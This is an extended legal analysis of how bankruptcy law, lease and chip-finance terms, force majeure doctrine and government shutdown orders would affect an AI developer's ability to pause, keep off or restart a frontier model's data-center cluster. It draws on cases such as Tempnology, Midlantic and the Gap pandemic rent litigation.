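Some lenders have tried to hold the veto themselves. One lender, BCL, agreed to delay foreclosing on a Michigan vacation resort for two months in return for becoming a "Special Member" of the company that owned it. This gave BCL a veto over bankruptcy, but no share of the profits and no duty to consider anyone's interests except its own. The company missed the new deadline and filed for bankruptcy without BCL's consent the day before the foreclosure sale. Judge Barnes (2016), in *In re Lake Michigan Beach Pottawattamie Resort LLC*, held that the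 veto was void. He reasoned that such a veto is valid only if the director holding it owes the company the usual duties, which sometimes require a vote to file against the lender's wishes.

Two months later a Delaware judge, Kevin Carey, reached a similar result in the case of Intervention Energy. The company's main lender had obtained a veto over bankruptcy about six months before the filing, through a single "golden share" (McGuireWoods, *Delaware Court Voids LLC Agreement Provision Giving Creditor Veto Over Bankruptcy*, 2016). Carey held that federal public policy forbids a veto whose only purpose is to let a creditor block bankruptcy. He declined to decide how far Delaware law lets the members of an LLC sign away the right to file for bankruptcy (Skadden, 2017).

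But a veto over a bankruptcy filing can hold if its owner has a substantial investment in the company. In *Franchise Services of North America* (2018), an investor had paid $15 million for shares in a car rental company, which also owed the investor's parent $3 million. The company's charter required the investor's consent to a bankruptcy filing, but the company filed without it. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the dismissal of the case. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Franchise Servs. of N. Am. v. United States Trs* (2018), the court held that a genuine shareholder may block a filing even if it is also a creditor and owes the company no fiduciary duty. The judges limited the ruling to those facts and did not decide whether golden shares are valid.

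If Blue Owl's funds have a veto over a bankruptcy filing by the Hyperion venture, courts would probably enforce it, because the funds invested about $3 billion. They would be much less likely to enforce a veto held by a lender with one token share. A veto held by an SPV's independent director falls somewhere in between. Delaware lets an LLC remove a manager's fiduciary duties, but in Barnes's view those duties made the director's veto enforceable, so a lender that insisted on removing all of them might end up with a veto that courts wouldn't enforce.

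A company does not have to be insolvent to file for bankruptcy, as the law firm Vorys notes in discussing General Growth's subsidiaries. But a rich developer could not file just to escape an unwanted data center lease. In *Integrated Telecom Express* (2004), a company with more than $100 million in cash filed mainly to reduce its landlord's claim. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware threw out the case because the company was not in financial distress.

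### Seven months to decide, at full rent

Suppose Anthropic had paused its cluster at Hawesville, Kentucky, ran out of cash, and filed on March 1, 2029. The automatic stay, which halts most creditor action, would begin that day without a hearing. TeraWulf could not evict Anthropic, and the owner of the chips could not repossess them. A utility cannot cut off a bankrupt customer over bills from before the filing, but in chapter 11 it can cut off service after 30 days if the customer hasn't given acceptable security for later bills.

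The automatic stay protects only the company that filed for bankruptcy. TeraWulf could still demand payment under Google's guarantee if it was in force, and the utility could still cut off Justified DataPower, the TeraWulf subsidiary that buys the site's electricity. The stay also has an exception for governments enforcing safety laws.

Anthropic would have 120 days, until June 29, to decide whether to keep its building leases. The judge could extend the deadline by 90 days, to September 27, but any further extension would need TeraWulf's consent. If Anthropic missed the deadline, it would lose the leases. Until it decided, it would have to pay the full rent as it came due, although the judge could let it delay some of the first 60 days' rent until the end of that period. At an average of $950 million a year, rent for the seven months to September 27 would total about $547 million. Payments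 on leased chips would resume after 60 days unless the judge ordered otherwise.

If a bankrupt company owns its chips and has pledged them as collateral, the lenders can ask for "adequate protection", which usually means payments to make up for the collateral's falling value. If chips worth $3 billion were losing 30 percent of their value a year, those payments would come to about $75 million a month. If the company couldn't provide the protection, the judge could let the lenders take the chips. The owner of an idle cluster probably can't afford a long stay in bankruptcy, though the owner of an office building often can, because the building loses value slowly.

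Congress also gave less time to companies that do little except own one building. After 90 days, a mortgage lender can normally have the stay lifted unless the company has proposed a workable plan or begun paying monthly interest. TeraWulf's $3.2 billion of Lake Mariner bonds carry 7.75 percent interest, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*. A building company with a mortgage of that size and rate would have to pay about $21 million a month in interest, assuming the building was worth at least as much as the debt.

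### Keeping, dropping or passing on a contract

A bankrupt company can assume or reject its leases and other contracts that both sides are still performing. Assuming a contract means keeping it with all its burdens, while rejecting it counts as a breach. The company can also assume a contract and assign it to someone else. The judge has to approve each choice but usually accepts the company's business reasons.

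To assume a lease, the developer must pay what it owes and show that it can perform in future. If the lease required it to operate the site, the developer could keep the cluster off while deciding whether to assume the lease. If it then assumed the lease, it would have to start operating and compensate the landlord for losses from the idle period. A lease that required only rent would not create this problem.

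Many contracts let one side end them if the other becomes insolvent or files for bankruptcy. Once a bankruptcy case begins, these clauses are mostly unenforceable against the bankrupt company. A clause triggered by unpaid rent still applies, but the company can keep the lease by paying what it owes.

The rule against insolvency clauses does not cover promises to lend. If AI XPV Platform filed for bankruptcy while its investors were still releasing their loan in stages, they could refuse to release the rest. The rule also protects only the bankrupt company, not its guarantors, so Nvidia would still owe lenders at SB Energy's campus in Ohio if a tenant's insolvency triggered Nvidia's guarantee.

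Bankruptcy differs most from ordinary leasing in how it treats the assignment of a lease to a new tenant. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that clauses against assignment are generally unenforceable in bankruptcy. The landlord can demand evidence that the new tenant will meet the lease's terms, but cannot reject that tenant for being a rival or for having plans the landlord dislikes. After the transfer, the old tenant's estate owes nothing for later breaches, whereas a tenant that assigns a lease outside bankruptcy usually stays liable. Either a safety institute with a wealthy backer or a company that wanted to restart training immediately could take over a data center this way.

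A bankrupt company often can't transfer a nonexclusive patent or copyright license without the owner's consent, because the license normally covers only that company and bankruptcy law respects that limit. Judges in Delaware also require consent for the bankrupt company to assume the license itself. A developer might need such a license to use the software that runs its cluster, or to keep using a model it had built on someone else's. The law firm Baker Donelson warns lawyers not to take for granted that a licensed model "travels freely with the estate".

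### When the developer fails

A bankrupt developer can lawfully give up a cluster for much less than the remaining rent. When a bankrupt tenant rejects a lease of real property, section 502(b)(6) of the Bankruptcy Code caps the landlord's claim for future rent. The limit is one year's rent or 15 percent of what remains of the lease, whichever is greater, but never more than three years' rent. The landlord can also claim any rent that was already unpaid.

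If Anthropic's 20-year Hawesville leases, worth about $19 billion in total, were a single lease with level rent and Anthropic rejected it at the start, 15 percent of the term would be three years:

0.15 × 20 years × $950 million = $2.85 billion

That sum is the most the landlord could claim, and the landlord may receive much less. If unsecured creditors received 40 cents on the dollar, TeraWulf would get $1.14 billion. To claim the full amount, it would also have to show a real loss of at least $2.85 billion, which it might not have if another tenant quickly took the buildings.

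Judges disagree about what the 15 percent measures. Under the "time approach", the landlord can claim up to the rent due in the first 15 percent of the remaining lease term. Under the "rent approach", the landlord can claim up to 15 percent of all the remaining rent. The two approaches give the same cap if the rent is level, but the rent approach gives a higher one if the rent rises. The law firm Pillsbury gives the example of a ten-year lease whose rent climbs from $100,000 to $400,000 a year. The cap is $150,000 under the time approach and $300,000 under the rent approach.

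The table applies both readings to the $19 billion lease. The last two columns assume that the rent starts at $707 million and rises 3 percent a year, which also totals $19 billion. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Years left | Future rent, if level | Cap, if level | Cap, rising rent, time approach | Cap, rising rent, rent approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.0 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 1.43 | 1.44 | 1.63 |
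| 5 | 4.75 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The time and rent approaches give the same result at the start of a 20-year lease, when both reach the three-year ceiling, and near its end, when both give one year's rent. They can differ in the years between. The law firm Jones Day (2023) describes the time approach as the majority view. New York's bankruptcy judges had long preferred the rent approach, until Judge Michael Wiles rejected it in 2023 in Cortlandt Liquidating, the bankruptcy of the former Century 21 department stores. A federal district judge upheld that ruling in March 2024.

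The Cortlandt case also involved Century 21's guarantee of an affiliate's lease. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that the landlord claimed $44.4 million under it. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2024), the district judge held that the cap protects a guarantor that is itself in chapter 11. The cap does not protect a solvent guarantor, because section 502 limits only claims against a bankrupt company's estate. If Anthropic went bankrupt while Google was still supporting the Hawesville leases, Google would owe TeraWulf whatever the guarantee required. Google could then claim reimbursement from Anthropic's estate only up to the capped amount, so it could bear most of the loss.

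Chip leases have no cap either, because the section covers only real property. Suppose a developer rejected a five-year, $50 billion chip lease, about as large as SpaceX's, at the start of its term, and the owner recovered $20 billion by leasing or selling the racks to others. The owner could claim the other $30 billion, compared with only one year's rent, $10 billion, if the building cap applied. A developer's largest unsecured creditor might therefore be the company that owned its chips, even if the developer had promised a similar amount of rent for its buildings.

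Some chip leases may legally be secured loans. Under state law, a lease that the user cannot end early counts as a secured loan if it lasts for the rest of the equipment's useful life, or if the user can buy the equipment at the end for almost nothing. A five-year lease may cover most of a chip's useful life, so whether it is a true lease would be open to dispute. If the judge treated the deal as a loan, the developer would own the racks, subject to the lender's claim on them. It could keep them by paying the lender their value over time under a chapter 11 plan, but it could not reject the contract.

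A developer that assumed its building lease and later rejected it would lose much of the benefit of the cap. The next two years' rent, $1.9 billion at Hawesville, would count as a bankruptcy expense, which the estate pays before ordinary debts. Managers who wanted to keep a cluster idle would therefore have good reason to delay assuming the lease as long as the judge allowed.

### When the cloud company fails

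A bankrupt cloud company can reject a customer's contract and stop providing computing, even if the customer has paid every bill. The customer then has a claim for damages that may be worth little. A customer paying for an idle cluster would be safer than most, since it would provide income at little cost to the company. The risk is greater if computing prices have risen and the company can rent the machines to someone else for more, as Core Scientific hoped to do after dropping Celsius.

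The Supreme Court held 8–1 in *Mission Product v. Tempnology* (2019) that rejecting a contract in bankruptcy breaches it but does not undo it. Tempnology had licensed its trademarks to Mission, then went bankrupt and rejected the contract. The ruling meant Mission could keep using the marks. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a dealer that leases out a photocopier and promises to service it. If the dealer goes bankrupt and rejects the contract, it can stop servicing the machine but cannot take it back while the customer keeps paying.

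Kagan's example would help a developer that leased particular racks from a cloud company, but not one that bought a quantity of computing, because that developer never received a right to any particular machine. Anthropic's arrangement with Fluidstack combines a lease with operating services, so under her reasoning Anthropic might keep the space but lose the services.

If Fluidstack filed for bankruptcy in the United States, Google might also have trouble using its right to take over the Lake Mariner lease. The recognition agreement treats Fluidstack as having signed the transfer even if it refuses. But the lease would belong to Fluidstack's estate, and Google would be taking it because Fluidstack was insolvent. The stay and the rule against insolvency clauses would probably block the transfer unless the judge allowed it. Fluidstack might assign the lease to Google voluntarily or look for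 a higher bidder. If Fluidstack rejected the lease instead, Google could deal directly with the landlord. The outcome would matter to Anthropic because Google promised large customers a 12-month transition only if it took over the lease.

### When the SPV fails

A developer has stronger rights if the bankrupt company is its landlord. Under section 365(h), when a bankrupt landlord rejects a lease, the tenant can either leave or stay for the rest of the term, including any renewals. If it stays, it keeps paying rent but can deduct the value of anything the landlord stops providing. So a landlord's bankruptcy does not by itself end a pause or force a restart.

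The tenant can stay only if the lease term has begun. If the landlord went bankrupt before handing over a building, which could still happen at Hyperion or Hawesville, the tenant could be left with an unsecured claim and no data center.

Even under section 365(h), a landlord that has rejected the lease can stop supplying power and cooling, and a lower rent is poor compensation for a hall of chips that would overheat. A tenant that buys its own power and maintains its own equipment would be in a much better position. This is one advantage of the triple-net lease, which is otherwise a disadvantage for a tenant that wants to pause.

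Section 365(h) of the Bankruptcy Code does not cover chips, but a chip lease closely resembles the photocopier lease that Justice Kagan used as an example in Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology (2019). In her example, a customer can keep using the copier as long as it pays, even if the dealer goes bankrupt and rejects the lease. If AI XPV Platform went bankrupt and rejected Anthropic's lease, Anthropic would have a good argument for keeping the racks on the same terms.

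A sale could still endanger these rights. Section 363 of the Code lets a judge approve a sale of property "free and clear" of other people's interests in it. In *Precision Industries v. Qualitech Steel* (2003), a bankrupt owner sold a warehouse that a tenant held on a ten-year lease. The tenant had notice of the sale but did not object, and a federal appeals court held that the sale had ended the tenant's right to possession. Other judges have preferred to protect tenants, but a developer should still object before the sale and ask the judge to protect its lease. A paused developer with few staff left at the site could easily miss the notice.

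Creditors might also ask the judge to combine the SPV's property and debts with those of its sponsor. Quinn Emanuel expects such disputes in AI finance, along with claims that an SPV's purchase of its assets was really a loan secured by them. Judges rarely combine companies that kept separate accounts. If a judge did, the SPV's lenders would share its assets with the sponsor's creditors, and the sponsor's managers would have far more control over whether to keep the cluster.

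### Whether managers could keep a pause going

Before a bankruptcy filing, creditors would find it difficult to challenge a short pause that a struggling developer's directors adopted on expert advice, even if it left expensive machines idle. Delaware directors owe their duties to the company even when it is insolvent. Insolvency gives creditors a right to sue on the company's behalf, though creditors of a Delaware LLC usually lack that right. Judges generally defer to directors who made an honest, informed decision. Barnes notes that most states add a duty to consider creditors' interests once a company is insolvent, and that Michigan is a rare exception.

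After a filing, the managers must try to get the most value for the estate. They can make ordinary business decisions without asking the judge, and leaving a training run switched off for a few more weeks might be one. But deleting the weights or scrapping the chips would need the judge's approval after notice to creditors, who would object strongly if the model was the company's most valuable asset.

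The managers' best argument would be that a restart could cost the creditors money. In *Reading v. Brown* (1968), a fire in a building run by a bankruptcy receiver spread to neighboring property, and the neighbors blamed the receiver's negligence. The Supreme Court held that damages for such negligence rank as an expense of the bankruptcy, ahead of the company's earlier debts. If a bankrupt developer carelessly restarted a dangerous model, the people harmed could likewise be paid before the lenders.

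This gives creditors a reason to accept a pause, but it may be too weak. Suppose a restart would earn the estate $200 million and had a 1 percent chance of causing $30 billion of harm. The expected harm is $300 million, so the restart is a bad bet for society. But if the estate is worth only $10 billion, creditors can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is $100 million and they would gain on average by restarting. The managers would then need another argument for the pause, such as the risk of losing insurance or customers.

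Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This would help them defend a pause while the company was solvent. Whether it could justify a loss to creditors in bankruptcy is largely untested, and a judge might well rule that a company's public purpose gives it no right to spend its lenders' money.

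Creditors could ask the judge to appoint a trustee if they had evidence of serious mismanagement or a good reason why a trustee would serve them better. They could also ask to move the case to chapter 7 if the estate was losing money with little prospect of recovery, and an idle cluster with $950 million of annual rent would fit that description. But the machines would probably stay off until someone bought them, because a chapter 7 trustee can run a business only with the judge's permission and for a limited time.

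The pause could last longer if creditors agreed to it. A chapter 11 plan can limit what the reorganized company does with a model, and lenders might vote for such a plan if it repaid them with income from the company's other products.

### What a buyer could restart

A bankrupt company's assets usually go to the highest bidder, and what the buyer could run depends on which company failed.

| Bankrupt company | What a buyer could acquire | What it could run |
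|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, code, data and perhaps the leases | The paused model, on these or other machines |
| Cloud company | Machines, leases and customer contracts | Work for existing or new customers |
| SPV that owns the building | The building, usually with its tenant | Nothing while the tenant stays |
| SPV that owns the chips | The racks, usually with their lease | Its own models, once the lease ended |

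Only a sale by the developer puts the paused model itself at risk. Character.AI, which runs a service for chatting with fictional characters, is a recent example. It filed for chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company's stated aim, "to engage in value-maximizing transactions for the benefit of its stakeholders." It also cites the news site 404 Media, which reported that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of the year and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August.

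The auction took place 50 days after the filing. The company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration for the brand, the apps, the AI models and other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Dent (2026) calls the buyer a mystery company in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. Disney won a license to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The judge was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

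Anyone who wanted safety conditions on the sale had to act quickly. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set November 18 as the deadline for general objections, six days before bids were due. After the auction, people could still object to the winning bidder, but only on a few listed grounds.

Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had asked for nine conditions on any sale of the Character.ai platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the company's draft contract for bidders, which sold everything "as is". The judge could still add conditions to the order approving the sale. The company has since said that the buyer won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18, so a sale can exclude sensitive assets if the seller agrees. It also said that the buyer is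 committed to high safety standards, but a statement in a press release is much harder to enforce than a contract term or the judge's order.

A developer that had retired a model as too dangerous would face the same problem. A buyer of the weights would not automatically be bound by the developer's decision to keep the model off. Even if the developer had promised an outside organization never to run the model again, its estate might reject that contract and treat the promise as a claim for damages. The organization could argue that money could not make up for a restart. In *In re Udell* (1994), a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about an employee's promise not to compete with a former employer, and held that bankruptcy did not wipe out the employer's right to an injunction. But a sale free and clear might release the buyer from the promise.

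Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a company with a license to patents, copyrights or trade secrets keep using them after the bankrupt owner rejects the contract, as long as the company keeps paying. If model weights qualify, which is not settled, a customer with its own licensed copy could keep running a model that the bankrupt developer wanted to retire. A customer that reached the model only through the developer's servers would lose access when those servers shut down.

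People who want to keep a model off could also try to buy it. Character.AI's platform and models sold for less than five months' worth of the company's 2026 computing bill. A frontier developer's weights would probably cost far more, and other AI companies would bid against a charity that wanted to keep them unused. Still, if the charity offered more money, the judge would have no reason to prefer a buyer that planned to use the model.

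## What changes when a government or court orders the shutdown

A developer that pauses by choice still owes everything it has promised to pay. If a government or court orders the shutdown, the developer may owe less, and creditors that take over the machines may be unable to restart them. The extent of these changes depends on the wording of the contract and the order.

Contract law has three main excuses for not performing. A force majeure clause lists events outside the parties' control, such as wars or government orders, and sets out which duties those events suspend. Courts can apply the other two excuses even if the contract doesn't mention them. Frustration ends a contract when an unforeseen event destroys both sides' purpose in making it. Illegality excuses a party from doing what a new law or order forbids, and judges often treat it as a kind of impossibility.

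A voluntary safety decision would rarely qualify for any of these legal excuses. Many force majeure clauses cover causes beyond a party's reasonable control, and a decision by the developer's own managers about a model they built is hardly beyond its control. The decision doesn't make training illegal, and it doesn't frustrate a lease if the machines can still do safer work. The developer could argue that the excuse is the danger it discovered, not its decision to stop, but it would then have to explain why nobody could have foreseen that danger. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) points out that Anthropic told prospective shareholders in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

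### Rent during the pandemic closures

In 2020 many American tenants stopped paying rent after state governors closed their businesses, so judges had to decide how a safety order affects a lease. They reached different results in two of the cases, largely because the leases were worded differently.

Hitz Restaurant Group, which ran a restaurant in Chicago, filed for bankruptcy in February 2020. On March 16 the governor of Illinois closed restaurant dining rooms but still allowed takeout and delivery. Hitz's lease excused either side from its obligations while government orders prevented or hindered performance. Unlike some leases, it did not exclude rent from this protection, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2020). The landlord argued that Hitz simply lacked money, which the clause ruled out as an excuse, and that the restaurant had "elected not to operate its business" (quoted in Mayer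 Brown, *An Act of God, or Another Failing Restaurant?*, 2020).

In *Hitz Restaurant Group* (2020), the US Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Illinois attributed the restaurant's unpaid rent to the governor's order and excused Hitz from paying part of it. Hitz owed all of March's rent, which was due on the 1st, before the order. For April through June it owed at least 25 percent, because it admitted it could still use about a quarter of the premises, mainly the kitchen.

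Gap rented space on Lexington Avenue in Manhattan for a Gap store and a Banana Republic. On March 17, 2020, it decided to close all its North American stores, five days before New York's order closing nonessential shops took effect. Gap stopped paying rent in April and then sued to get out of the lease. In *The Gap Inc. v. Ponte Gadea New York LLC* (2021), Judge Laura Taylor Swain rejected all five of Gap's arguments.

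Gap's lease also defined force majeure to include government controls in a public emergency. But the lease used the term only once, to give the tenant more time to fix breaches other than unpaid rent. The definition even hurt Gap's case, because under New York law frustration and impossibility both require an event that the parties could not have foreseen, and the lease had named this one. Swain also noted that Gap had offered curbside pickup at the two stores and reopened others in Manhattan, which suggested that keeping these two closed was a business decision.

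| | Hitz | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| What force majeure excused | Either side's obligations, with no exception for rent | Delay in fixing breaches other than unpaid rent |
| What the government closed | The dining room | The whole shop, for about 11 weeks |
| What the tenant could still do | Sell takeout from about 25 percent of the space | Store goods, and offer curbside pickup from June |
| Rent owed | All of March, then at least 25 percent | All of it |

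*Gap* is probably a better guide than *Hitz* for data centers. *Hitz* was a bankruptcy judge's preliminary ruling, and Pillsbury's *COVID-19 Executive Order Triggers Lease's Force Majeure Clause* predicts that courts will limit it to its facts and the wording of its clause. *Gap* applied New York law, and *The COVID-19 Pandemic Did Not Entitle Plaintiff Commercial Tenant to Rent Abatement* (Freeman 2021) reports that a New York appeals court reached the same result in June 2021 in a dispute over another Gap store. Lenders who insist on rent without deductions would also be unlikely to accept a clause like the one in *Hitz*.

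### What a similar order would do to a data center lease

Anthropic's rent at Hawesville, Kentucky, will average about $79 million a month. Suppose its leases had a clause like Hitz's, and on March 16 the government banned training there but let Anthropic keep serving customers. If Anthropic could use 40 percent of the site to serve them, it would owe all of March's rent and about $32 million for each of the next three months. It would save $142.5 million by the end of June, compared with nothing under a clause like Gap's.

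Even under Hitz's clause, Anthropic could end up saving no rent. A restaurant limited to takeout can't use its dining room, but a developer barred from training can often use the same chips to serve customers. The landlord would argue that Anthropic could still use the whole site and should pay the full rent.

If Anthropic had stopped training on its own in February, it would have owed full rent until the order took effect. A clause like Hitz's would therefore give a developer a financial reason to wait for an order instead of stopping as soon as it found a danger.

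The reason for the order may also matter. Hitz had done nothing to cause the Illinois governor's order closing dining rooms. If a regulator stopped one developer for ignoring safety rules, the landlord could argue that the developer had caused the order. The developer could more easily argue that an order covering the whole industry was outside its control.

Gap's clause would still help a developer that had promised to operate the site. As long as the developer took reasonable steps to comply, the landlord could not treat the idle machines as a default just because the order lasted more than 30 days.

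An order that forbids training does not make it illegal to pay rent. In 1941 a tenant in California leased a site for selling new cars. A few months later the federal government stopped most sales of new cars because of the war. The landlords offered to lower the rent and allow other uses, but the tenant moved out. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), California's Supreme Court held the tenant to the lease because wartime restrictions had been foreseeable and the site was still valuable.

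The result can differ if the lease allows only the banned activity. When Prohibition closed America's saloons, many courts released tenants whose leases allowed nothing but a saloon, but not tenants who could open another kind of business. A developer whose data center lease allowed general computing would be in the second group. It would have a much better argument for release if a permanent order banned all large-scale computing at the site. Swain cites a New York case in which a tenant got out of a lease because it could not open its restaurant until a public sewer was finished, almost three years later. In another case she cites, a four-month closure during a five-year lease was not enough. A six-week pause would take up less than 1 percent of a 20-year lease.

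A developer that buys computing from a cloud company may have a better excuse for not paying, depending on who receives the order. Under a take-or-pay contract, the developer normally pays only for capacity that the cloud company makes available. The developer might therefore owe nothing if the government ordered the cloud company to switch off the machines, but would have to pay if the government ordered the developer to stop training, because the machines would still be available.

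A shutdown order that excused customers from paying would pass the loss to the SPV or cloud company that had borrowed to buy the machines. Loan agreements seldom let a borrower skip interest because of force majeure. Many have an "illegality" clause, but it usually protects a lender that can no longer lawfully make or hold the loan. CoreWeave's SPV, for example, has 90 days to replace suspended customer contracts, whatever the reason. An order could therefore excuse the customer from paying and still leave the SPV in default.

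### Public safety and creditors in bankruptcy

If a developer goes bankrupt, a shutdown ordered under a safety law is better protected than one the developer chose itself. The automatic stay does not stop governments from enforcing laws that protect public health, safety and welfare (their "police power"). A regulator could therefore order a bankrupt developer to stop a training run and enforce the order without waiting for the bankruptcy to end. It could also seek a fine, but could collect it only through the bankruptcy.

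Obeying a safety order can cost creditors money. In *Penn Terra v. Department of Environmental Resources* (1984), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware let Pennsylvania enforce an order requiring a bankrupt coal company to repair the damage from its mines. The judges did not treat this as collecting a debt, even though the work would use up the company's money. An order to switch off a cluster fits more easily within the bankruptcy exception Pennsylvania relied on because it costs almost nothing to carry out, although creditors lose the income from the machines.

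A bankruptcy trustee can normally abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth. The Supreme Court limited that power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986). Quanta Resources had stored oil contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, in New York and New Jersey. After it went bankrupt, its trustee abandoned the New York site, withdrew the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system, and New York had to clean up the site. The Court held, 5–4, that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect the public from identified hazards. The majority added that a speculative future violation would not be enough to block abandonment.

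*Midlantic* would not stop a trustee from returning racks of idle chips to their lender, because idle chips do not leak hazardous material. The case would matter more if the servers held the weights of a dangerous model and a law required the company to erase them before giving up the servers, because the trustee could not escape that duty by abandoning them. But if the law referred only to possible future dangers from advanced AI, the creditors could argue against applying *Midlantic* by quoting the Court's warning about speculation.

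The Supreme Court of Canada gave safety duties even more weight in *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton* (2019), known as *Redwater*. Redwater Energy, an Alberta oil company, failed while owing its main lender about $5 million. Its receiver tried to sell the good wells and give up the rest, leaving others to plug and clean them. The Court ruled 5–2 that the sale money had to go toward that work before the lender received anything. The majority reasoned that the regulator was enforcing a duty to the public and was not a creditor seeking repayment.

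The effect on AI lenders would depend on what the law required. Suppose a bankrupt company's racks were worth $3 billion. If the company had to spend $50 million erasing the drives and securing the site, the lenders could still recover as much as $2.95 billion. If the company had to destroy the racks, they might recover almost nothing. Neither rule would make up for rent lost while the machines were off.

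Regulators' priority is less certain under American law. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the US Supreme Court treated a man's duty to clean up a waste site as an ordinary debt that bankruptcy could cancel. Ohio had already put a receiver in charge of the site, so in practice it wanted only money from him. A regulator would be in a stronger position if it kept asking for a cluster to stay off and did not turn its order into a claim for costs.

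### Which AI law could support such an order?

All of these environmental cases began with a law that the company already had to obey. The United States has no obvious equivalent for frontier training. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require audits. A judge could order a developer to publish a missing report, but that is a much milder order than shutting down a cluster.

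A federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have licensed auditors check whether developers are controlling catastrophic risks. But as Bullock points out, the draft doesn't make clear what happens if an auditor finds a developer's precautions inadequate. The draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI development, so it could remove some state powers without clearly creating a federal power to stop a training run.

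On June 12, 2026, the federal government used export-control law to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls the legal authority for the order potentially questionable. The order did not cover the computers, so Anthropic could have run other models on the same chips and would have had little basis for withholding rent.

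For now, an order to stop training may be more likely to come from a judge applying a general law. Florida asked for such an order in September 2026. Its attorney general wants to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, mostly over harm to ChatGPT users. Some of their demands would restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that the models were aligned with human values, according to *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026). If OpenAI went bankrupt, these states could probably continue their lawsuits under the police-power exception.

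A safety law that banned everyone from running a model would also bind anyone who bought the weights from a bankrupt developer, even though the buyer might escape the developer's private promises. An order that named only the developer would offer less protection, because a buyer could argue that it did not apply to a new owner.

### Compensation and requisition

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, but a shutdown order would not usually count as a taking. In 1942 the War Production Board closed many gold mines to free workers and equipment for the war. The owners sued for compensation, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court rejected their claim because the government had not taken possession of the mines or used them.

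A regulation can amount to a taking if it goes too far. Judges look at how much the owner lost, what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and what kind of action the government took. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A data center owner would have difficulty claiming compensation for a six-month ban on training, especially if the tenant still owed rent. An order to destroy the chips would support a stronger claim, though the government could reply that it was removing a public danger.

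Requisition is different because the government takes over the property for its own use, which would require legal authority. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no law allowed it. If Congress authorized a requisition of AI clusters, the government would have to pay their market value, or a fair rent if it needed them only temporarily.

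The developer might not receive any compensation the government pays. Leases often give most of it to the landlord, and secured loans commonly require the borrower to use it to repay the debt. If the government took a whole site permanently, the tenant would normally stop owing rent. If it took the site for six months, the tenant might still owe rent and have to claim the value of those months from the government. A requisition could therefore cost the developer less than a shutdown order, but the machines would stay idle only if the government chose to leave them off.

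### Amodei's outline and the nonprofits' lawsuit

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a federal law that would give the government much clearer powers over frontier models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the proposal that the government should be able to block a model's training, internal use or release if the model posed an unacceptable risk. An agency would first have to follow a defined process. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

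The outline is far from becoming law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that American AI legislation has largely stalled. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but the White House may oppose new rules.

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. They also argue that the companies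 are creating a public nuisance. As of November 13, no court had ruled on the case.

The table gives the likely effects if Congress adopted the outline or the nonprofits won. It assumes that neither the leases nor the order excuses rent.

| Measure | What the developer could still do | Rent | Loans behind the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking one training run | Train other models and serve customers | Due in full | No default if the rent arrives |
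| Blocking a release | Sell its older models | Due in full, but with less income to pay it | Higher risk of missed payments |
| A waiting period | Use the new model for most other work | Due in full | Little direct effect |
| A court order against further development | Probably keep serving existing models | Due in full | High risk if income falls at several developers |

Amodei's proposal could also make it harder for a developer to claim that a government block had frustrated its lease. A landlord could cite the essay to argue that a tenant signing after November 2026 must have foreseen such a power. Anthropic would find this argument especially hard to answer because its own chief executive proposed the power. A developer that wanted a rent reduction would need to negotiate an express clause, and the landlord's lenders would probably resist it or charge for it.

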